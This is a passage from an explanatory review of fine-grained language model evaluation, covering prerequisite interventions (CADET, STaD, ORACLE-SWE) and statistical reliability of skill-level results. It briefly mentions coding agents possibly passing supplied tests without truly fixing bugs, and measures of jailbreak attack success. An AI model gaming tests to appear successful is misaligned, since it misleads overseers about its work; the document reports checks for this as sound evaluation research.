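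Hu and colleagues use lower bounds because they can't assume that a better prerequisite never spoils an attempt, since even a wrong answer can help a model more than no answer. But an evaluator can run the same case with and without the better prerequisite and count how many attempts it rescues and how many it spoils, though some answers would change between runs by chance.

Hu and colleagues also calculate both scores for wrong answers. In a task about counting notes in sheet music, leaving out one perception prerequisite while supplying the rest turned 4–16% of the models' successes into failures. Replacing it with a wrong answer turned 27–73% into failures. Supplying only that prerequisite turned 51–59% of failures into successes when the others were left out, but at most 2% when the others were wrong.

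### Results for twelve models

The researchers tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. These are the average results on the 30 unit tasks that have prerequisites:

| Category | Unaided (NC) | Correct prerequisites (IC) | Wrong prerequisites (RC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
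| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

In the first column, the models do worst on cognitive tasks, which include counting, arithmetic and explaining causes. Correct prerequisites eliminated just over half of the errors on these tasks, but 75% of the errors on spatial tasks and 72% on temporal tasks remained. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that the more persistent weaknesses are spatial and temporal, which the first column alone doesn't show. Each category has only four to nine of these unit tasks, so the large gains are more certain than the exact order of the categories.

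The experiment also explains differences between models. Unaided, GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 on perception tasks and 0.59 on cognitive tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 and 0.48. With correct prerequisites, both models scored 0.91 on perception and 0.84 on cognitive tasks, even though their unaided scores suggest that Gemini is better at seeing and GPT-5.4 at reasoning.

### The most useful step to supply

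On the eight tasks that are not mainly long chains of similar steps, supplying only the prerequisite with the highest S-score gave 84% of the gain from supplying all the prerequisites. When the models were tested on each prerequisite separately, that one rarely had the lowest score. In the camera example, the fifth unit task had the lowest score, but supplying the viewpoint made the most difference to the result.

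The highest S-score predictably picks the best prerequisite to supply, because the score measures the gain from supplying it. The obvious alternative, supplying the weakest prerequisite, does worse. In tasks with about three prerequisites, it lost about 8 percentage points of the full gain. In tasks with about five, it produced only 36% of the full gain, compared with 76% for the prerequisite with the highest S-score. Choosing the weakest prerequisite would have led developers to the wrong step in many of these cases.

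A step can be weak without limiting the result if the model has another way to get the information, so finding the step that does limit it takes extra runs. With five prerequisites, the N-score and S-score for correct answers take 12 runs of each test case, including the ordinary run. Adding all the comparisons with wrong answers brings the total to 33.

### STaD: supplying steps in text problems

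An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, apply a similar method to text. They borrow the idea of scaffolding from education, where a teacher gives a learner temporary support. Their method works as follows:

1. A "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits a benchmark problem into steps and answers each one.
2. It rewrites the problem with the first answer built in, then with the first two, and so on up to the last step but one.
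3. The researchers keep the problem only if the teacher solves every version.
4. The model being tested tries the original problem and, if it fails, the rewritten versions.

The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of intermediate answers a model must be given to solve a problem. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model fails this problem, and fails again when told that she uses seven eggs. When also told that nine are left, it correctly answers $18, so k is 2. An and colleagues conclude that the model can multiply here, but can't combine subtraction and multiplication.

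They tested six small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of hard mathematics problems called Math-Hard, and ToT Arithmetic, which involves dates and times. On ToT Arithmetic, two of the models had nearly the same total score but different weaknesses:

| Result | Qwen2.5 3B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, solved unaided | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Converting and calculating durations, solved unaided | 45.9% | 21.3% |
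| Finding meeting times, solved unaided | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Finding meeting times, not solved with any help | 23.1% | 7.7% |

All six models often failed to find a meeting time until the prompt supplied both the overlap between people's schedules and the possible slots. Qwen2.5 7B solved 44% of the problems when given both, compared with 22% when given only the overlap.

An and colleagues also asked the models about each step separately. On GSM8K, the models correctly answered only 11–29% of the questions about extracting numbers from a text, but solved 78–94% of the full problems. Models could evidently solve a problem despite failing its extraction question, perhaps because the separate questions were unclear.

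The method can also reveal a fault largely unrelated to the test's subject. Llama 3.2 3B failed 59% of the 61 problems on converting and calculating durations even when the prompt supplied every step but the last, which was to write the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. An and colleagues describe such problems as fundamentally difficult for the model, but they acknowledge that the last step may be the cause, in which case more practice with durations would not help.

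STaD is less precise than CADET about which step failed, because it always supplies the answers to steps in order. If a model succeeds only after receiving the first two answers, it may have needed both or only the second. CADET can supply the second alone. An and colleagues accept this loss of precision because their aim is to find combinations of steps that cause trouble.

### Missing information in software repair

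The same approach works for coding agents, which use a language model to search, edit and run software. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, supplied agents with five kinds of information that they would normally have to find for themselves. The success rates on bug fixes were:

| Information supplied | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2% |
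| Where to edit the code | 37.1% |
| Which functions to use | 37.7% |
| Code that runs before and after the faulty part | 39.8% |
| Tests that the repair must pass | 67.3% |

By the S-score formula, giving the agents the tests for the repair turned at least 57% of the failures into successes, and giving them the place to edit did so for at least 18%. When given all five kinds of information, the agents completed at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark tested this way.

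The tests may have revealed the grading criteria to the agents. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of the agents' repairs by hand and had GPT-5 check the rest, and found none that merely satisfied the tests. They also replaced the tests with a written description of the requirements, which reduced the benefit by only 4%. This second check is weak because a description based on the hidden tests can reveal the same requirements.

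A better check gave a weaker model tests that a stronger model had written without seeing the real ones. These tests raised the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points, more than any other information from the stronger model did. Li and colleagues conclude that agents mainly lack a precise statement of the task. Some failures may therefore come from vague problem descriptions in the benchmarks rather than from poor programming.

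### Whether the steps are the right ones

All these experiments depend on how researchers divide a task into steps. In CADET's dice task, a model given the number of dots only has to add them up, while in the camera task, a model given the viewpoints and distances still has to work out the order of events. Intrinsic capability will be higher when the graph leaves less work for the final step, so the large gain on cognitive tasks may partly reflect where the researchers divided them.

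Hu and colleagues reply that their graphs need not be complete. They measure every success rate by running the model, so each result is valid for the prerequisites they chose, and they used the same rule to choose prerequisites in every category. This argument supports the individual measurements better than the comparison between categories, because the same rule can still leave very different amounts of work for the last step from one category to another.

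A language model generates STaD's steps, so An and colleagues repeated the ToT analysis with a second teacher, Claude Opus 4.6. On average, 3.7 of each model's five most common problem areas stayed the same. The broad findings are fairly stable, but a developer who acted on the full list would sometimes work on a different skill depending on the teacher.

These evaluations may also leave out problems that don't divide neatly into steps. CADET's annotators discarded 323 of 1,467 candidate cases because they could not label them clearly. STaD kept 773 of 1,324 Math-Hard problems, and Granite 3.3 8B's accuracy was 46.4% on those, compared with 36.6% on the full set. The remaining problems are easier than those the models would be given elsewhere, and may also be easier to divide into steps.

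Another objection is that a model may not use the chosen steps. It might recognise the order of the camera views from a detail such as a moving car, without estimating any viewpoint. Hu and colleagues respond that the graph describes the task and that the scores measure how much a model depends on each step. Giving models the correct prerequisites raised the average score of every model in every category.

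Those gains show that the models can use the supplied answers, but not that they would have tried to work out those answers themselves. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how a model responds to information in the prompt, not what happens inside it. A high S-score is therefore a reason to try training a model on that step, but it doesn't guarantee that the training will work. Neither Hu and colleagues nor An and colleagues tested whether it does.

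### Whether a supplied answer gives too much away

Supplying the answer to a step may help a model because it hints at the final answer, even if the model could have done the step alone. In CADET's maze task, supplied answers would certainly have given such hints, since every step asks which exit is the right one. The researchers therefore withheld the earlier answers and marked only the path so far.

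They also ran two checks on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Without help, the two models averaged 0.53 on the unit tasks that have prerequisites. The average rose to 0.58 when the models were given the prerequisite questions without answers, to 0.71 with written answers, and to 0.74 with answers and drawings on the image. Most of the gain comes from the answers, although the drawings mattered more for some perception steps. These checks rule out the wording of the questions as the main explanation, but they can't show whether the answers helped by repairing a failed step or by giving a hint, because a correct answer does both.

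An and colleagues' check has the same limitation. They took problems the models had solved only with help and replaced the supplied values with empty placeholders. Accuracy dropped from 100% to about 12%. They interpret this as evidence against leaked information, but a leak would produce the same drop, because the placeholders remove any hint along with the answer.

The placeholders may make some problems impossible to solve. In the example that An and colleagues give the teacher, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. The rewritten problem gives the total of $130,000 and omits the cost of repairs. If a placeholder replaced the total, no model could work out the man's profit.

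### Why wrong answers sometimes help

Supplied answers can raise a model's score without repairing a failed step. On cognitive tasks in CADET, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong prerequisite answers than with none, and the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.45. On perception and spatial tasks, wrong prerequisite answers lowered the scores of all 12 models.

One likely reason is that a wrong answer comes with a useful question, which points the model to what it should look for. In the check on two models, the questions alone raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points in a category, enough to account for a gain of this size. The wrong answers can also help. For numerical questions, Hu and colleagues chose values close to the truth, such as within 2 of a correct answer of 5, so a model given 6 instead of 5 still has a good estimate.

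The effect was larger in a task where models follow movement rules through many steps. By the fourteenth step, a history of wrong answers raised their accuracy in choosing the next action by about 30 percentage points, roughly as much as a correct history did. Even wrong answers may have shown the models what form the next answer should take.

Hu and colleagues say they chose wrong answers at random so that every model would get the same false information, not to imitate the mistakes a model makes by itself. Resilience capability therefore measures how well a model handles false statements in its prompt, and a model that scores well on it may still be misled by its own errors.

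## How reliable fine-grained results are

Trees, skill profiles and interventions on single steps all replace one result with many smaller ones, each based on fewer answers. A developer who plans to act on a list of ten weak skills needs to know how many are real weaknesses.

### Sampling error

If a benchmark's n items are a random sample of the possible questions, and a model's true success rate is p, the 95% interval around its measured accuracy is about

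±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model with 60% accuracy, this gives:

| Items | Interval |
|---|---|
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | ±0.8 points |
| 246 (an average MMLU subject) | ±6 points |
| 40 (a small node in a tree) | ±15 points |

A model that scores 60% on the 40-item node may therefore have a true success rate from 45% to 75%. The difference in scores between two such nodes is uncertain by about 21 points either way.

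Comparisons are more precise if both models answer the same items. Suppose model A solves 24 of the 40 items and model B solves 20. If they answered separate samples, the 10-point gap has a margin of ±22 points. If they answered the same items, and A alone solved six while B alone solved two, the margin is ±14 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons. The software package it introduces reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, whereas EvalTree can report a weakness based on five.

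These intervals assume that items are independent. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in four security tests by similarity of meaning. They estimate that the total number of prompts is 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent prompts. At the upper end, 40 items would count as only about seven independent items, and the interval would widen to ±36 points. That interval is probably too wide, because the estimate counts each group of similar prompts as a single item. But a tree groups similar items together, so near-duplicates may be more common in a node than in the whole benchmark.

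The interval for the total can also be too narrow. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) points out that MMLU's items are not interchangeable, because they are grouped by subject. The ±0.8-point margin applies only to the 57 subjects in the test. If a model's accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, a claim about academic subjects in general has a margin of about ±4 points.

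### False weaknesses

When an evaluator tests many nodes, some can look weak by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 50% on every node of a 100-node tree. If an evaluator tests each node against a 50% threshold at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, as EvalTree does, about five nodes will look weak although none is below the threshold. According to *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 64% for 20 independent tests and more than 99% for 100.

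The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 100 nodes, a node counts as weak only if its p-value, the probability of getting so few right answers if the true success rate were at the threshold, is at most 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses. The evaluator sorts the p-values of all m nodes from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most q × r / m, and reports the first r nodes. Here q is the share of false alarms the evaluator will accept. Suppose that q is 5% and that only five of the 100 p-values are below 0.05:

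| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0025 |

Without correction, the evaluator would report all five nodes. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three and Bonferroni keeps one.

Both corrections also make the test more likely to miss real weaknesses. With 40 items and a 50% threshold, an uncorrected test flags a node at 14 or fewer right answers, while a Bonferroni-corrected test flags it only at nine or fewer. If the model's true success rate on the node is 35%, the uncorrected test detects the weakness 57% of the time and the corrected test 6% of the time.

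Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how misleading an unchecked pattern can be. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and looked for question properties that went with more or fewer errors. In one analysis, 20 of 34 properties showed a gap of at least 10 points in error rate, but only one gap was larger than nearly all those produced by randomly shuffling the labels. That gap was 36 points on the questions used for the search and 5 points on questions they had set aside.

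However, their method would have missed most real patterns of moderate size. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, it confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Its detection rate reached 80% only for differences of about 36 to 47 points, depending on the test. Finding no weaknesses in a search of this size is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

The problem is worse when a language model proposes the patterns. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* that 40% to 95% of the patterns reported by such searches were false. They then used half of the queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them, correcting for the number of tests. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average. The patterns concerned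 behaviour in general, such as how often an image model draws a certain kind of cat, so the figures may differ for skills.

### Partial pooling

Corrections determine which low results to report, but they don't make the estimates more accurate. Partial pooling can, by combining each node's result with the average of related nodes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model in which the estimate for a node is

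(c + νμ) / (n + ν),

where c is the number of right answers out of n, and μ is the average success rate of the related nodes. The average counts for as much as ν items. Suppose μ is 60% and ν is 40. A node with 10 of 40 items right has a raw accuracy of 25% and a pooled estimate of 42.5%. A node with 100 of 400 right has the same raw accuracy but a pooled estimate of 28%, because it has more evidence of its own. The statistical model estimates ν from the data: the less the nodes differ from one another, the larger ν is.

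*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this idea at several levels at once, with items grouped within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. One example compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. Pooling led to much the same conclusions as ordinary tests, as expected with so many items.

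Pooling should help small nodes more, but their estimates also depend more on its assumptions. The settings in that example assume that benchmarks in the same domain differ very little. If their spread were 0.1 on the package's scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy, the domain average would carry as much weight as 400 items, so a node's own 40 items would hardly affect its estimate. The package can estimate a wider spread from the data, but a few small nodes give it little evidence. Pooling also pulls a node towards the wrong average if the node is in the wrong branch of the tree.

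*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later test by the package's developers, compared four methods. Those that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they were not. On a benchmark for AI agents, the pooled estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the main alternative, which resamples whole groups of items. The US standards agency NIST was more cautious about similar statistical models. It found that they gave about the same accuracy figures as simpler methods and estimated uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions.

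### Prompt wording and other choices

Adding test items reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effects of how an evaluator runs the test. In *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory*, Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025) report that much of the variation in model rankings comes from hidden implementation choices rather than differences in capability. They call this the "benchmark iceberg".

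For agents, one such choice is the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Some models may work better with a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark, which can change the ranking on that benchmark even if the models' average abilities stay the same. Adding tasks won't correct this if every task uses the same scaffold.

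If rewording the prompt shifts a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for all of MMLU widens from ±0.8 to ±4 points, so wording matters far more than sampling. For a node of 40 items, the interval barely changes, from ±15.2 to ±15.7. These figures assume that wording has the same effect on every node. If an instruction about the answer format causes errors mainly in calculations, it can make arithmetic look weak while hardly changing the overall score.

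Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with Humanity's Last Exam. Of the responses they collected from 37 models, 8.2% contained no readable answer, mostly because the output was empty or a request had failed. For several models, these gaps were concentrated in particular subjects. Counting them as wrong answers would have made the models look weak in those subjects for unrelated reasons, so the researchers based their main analysis on the 29 models with nearly complete sets of answers.

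So far, few studies have directly measured how much prompt wording changes scores on individual skills. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers a way to estimate this from a few runs. It treats the prompt templates tested as a sample from the many possible ones and estimates how much performance varies across templates.

### Predicting results on other tasks

One way to choose between methods is by predictive validity, meaning how well their results predict performance elsewhere. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, gave each method a few of those models' answers, and used it to predict the models' accuracy on 112 tasks that those answers did not cover.

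The best method combined adaptive testing with a form of IRT that includes a general ability and a few extra dimensions. Its predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 items, and by less than 6 after 128. IRT with a single ability did about as well with 16 items but worse on every task with 128. As in Zhu's data, one factor explained most of the variance (almost 70% here), but the extra dimensions still improved prediction.

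With 1,024 items chosen in advance, a plain regression did best, but it had the advantage of being fitted separately to each task it predicted.

A simple average of a model's own answers can't predict a task the model hasn't tried. The researchers therefore gave it the other models' average on that task, so its error stayed the same however many answers it saw. The fairer comparison uses answers from the same task as the one to predict. These are the average errors in percentage points:

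| Method | 2 items | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, pooled with other models' results | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| IRT, one ability | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| IRT, several abilities | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The average is a poor choice with a handful of items but nearly as good as the other methods with 128. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against only 128 held-out items. On a task with a true success rate of 60%, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measured rate by about 3.5 points on average.

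Items also differ in cost. On GPT-4o, an item about errors in tables cost 60 times as much to run as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues made their program weigh an item's information against its expected length, which cut the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 22,000. Choosing items by cost alone worked badly.

Careful selection of test items matters mainly when only a few can be used. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that informed selection did not reliably beat random selection at recovering a full ranking of 12 models, though this task was easy and random subsets already came close.

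The tasks in WILD were new only to the ten models set aside. The other 55 had already answered every item, so the methods had information about each item's difficulty that would not be available for a truly new task. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, and most of the tasks are short. Because the extra dimensions have no names, the comparison does not test whether trees or skill profiles predict well.

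### Different groupings of the same items

Errors in skill labels can weaken or distort a result, no matter how many items there are. In the checks described earlier, people accepted between 79% and 97% of the labels written by language models. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of geometry items and 80% of everything else, but one in five items labelled "geometry" belongs elsewhere. Its geometry score will be 40%, so the weakness will look milder than it is. If the labelling model tends to label any hard problem "geometry", the tested model can also appear weak at geometry when it isn't.

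Even without clear mistakes, two sensible groupings can lead to different conclusions. Llewellyn and colleagues give an example from a security test of two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. They estimated how often a type of attack succeeds by giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, and grouped the prompts in three ways:

| Grouping | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple average) | 31% | 21% |
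| By the words they contain | 25% | 24% |
| By meaning, using an embedding model | 26% | 24% |
| By people | 20% | 23% |

The simple average makes Mamba look clearly easier to attack, while the human grouping makes Pythia look slightly easier, even though the answers are the same in every row. In another test, the two automatic groupings gave Pythia success rates of 67% and 73%, with intervals that did not overlap. An interval calculated for one grouping therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the grouping.

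Composite scores have the same problem. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would effectively double its weight in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

There is less evidence on how reliable capability trees are. SkillEval's labels changed considerably when the labelling model could see the solutions, and on average 3.7 of the five main problem areas in STaD remained when the teacher model changed. A direct test would be to build many trees from one benchmark, using different labelling and embedding models, and count how often each weak node reappears. No such test seems to have been published. Until one is, a developer can build a second tree and prioritise the weaknesses that appear in both.

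### Published weaknesses as training targets

A detailed public profile also shows developers where they could gain points most easily. Zeng and colleagues' experiment shows that training on a list of weak skills can raise a benchmark score, and on held-out items this is a real improvement. But developers could train models on the kinds of question in a published node and neglect the rest of the skill, and the node's score would then no longer represent that skill. It is not known whether companies already do this.

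If a model's score on a weak node rises after the node is published, the rise would be weak evidence that the model improved. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 60% on each of 100 nodes, and each node is tested with 40 items. The lowest node score will be about 41% by chance, and on a fresh set of items that node's score should return to about 60%. A developer who trained the model on that skill could credit the training with a 19-point gain even if it had no effect. To distinguish real improvement from this effect, evaluators need private items for the published weak nodes and for some comparable nodes that they did not publish.

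### What each kind of user needs

Someone ranking models for general use can rely on a single score, because results on most benchmarks rise and fall together. The score should come with an interval for the difference between models adjacent in the ranking, measured on the same items under the same conditions. The top models will often be tied. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that precision drops sharply at the level of the strongest models.

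A general score is adequate for shortlisting models for a particular task, but the final choice needs a test with items from the task itself. About 370 items give an interval of ±5 points at 60% accuracy, and fewer may be enough if all the candidate models answer the same items. If the work has several parts, the buyer can weight the result for each part by its importance. The resulting single score is adequate as long as strength in one part can make up for errors in another, but the bank that needs skill D should look at the result for D alone.

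A developer repairing a model needs more than a single score. A false alarm usually wastes only some training, so it makes sense to accept a false discovery rate of 10% or 20% rather than use a Bonferroni correction and miss most of the real weaknesses. The developer should then confirm the main weaknesses on new items and, where a task has separate steps, supply the correct answer to the suspected step to see whether the result improves. The total score is still useful for checking that the repair hasn't harmed other skills.

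Evaluators have the opposite priority when they judge whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, because missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm. An average over many skills is inadequate here, since one strong skill may be enough to cause harm. A safety score can also combine results that measure different things. Ai2's example is WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that a model should not refuse. Results on the harmful requests mostly reflect safety, while those on the harmless ones are more closely related to general reasoning.

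Luettgau and colleagues discuss a threshold of 25% right answers, above which a model would count as dangerous. A model that gets 8 of 40 items right scores below it, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 35%, so its true rate could be above the threshold. Pooling results across related skills can also hide a dangerous one. If the related skills average 10% and carry the weight of 40 items, a model that gets 10 of 20 items right on one dangerous skill has a pooled estimate of 23%, just under the threshold. The evaluator should therefore report the unpooled result and the upper end of its interval for each dangerous skill, using the prompts and scaffold that bring out the model's best performance. A low success rate per attempt may not be reassuring either, because someone who can try 100 times at 2% per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.
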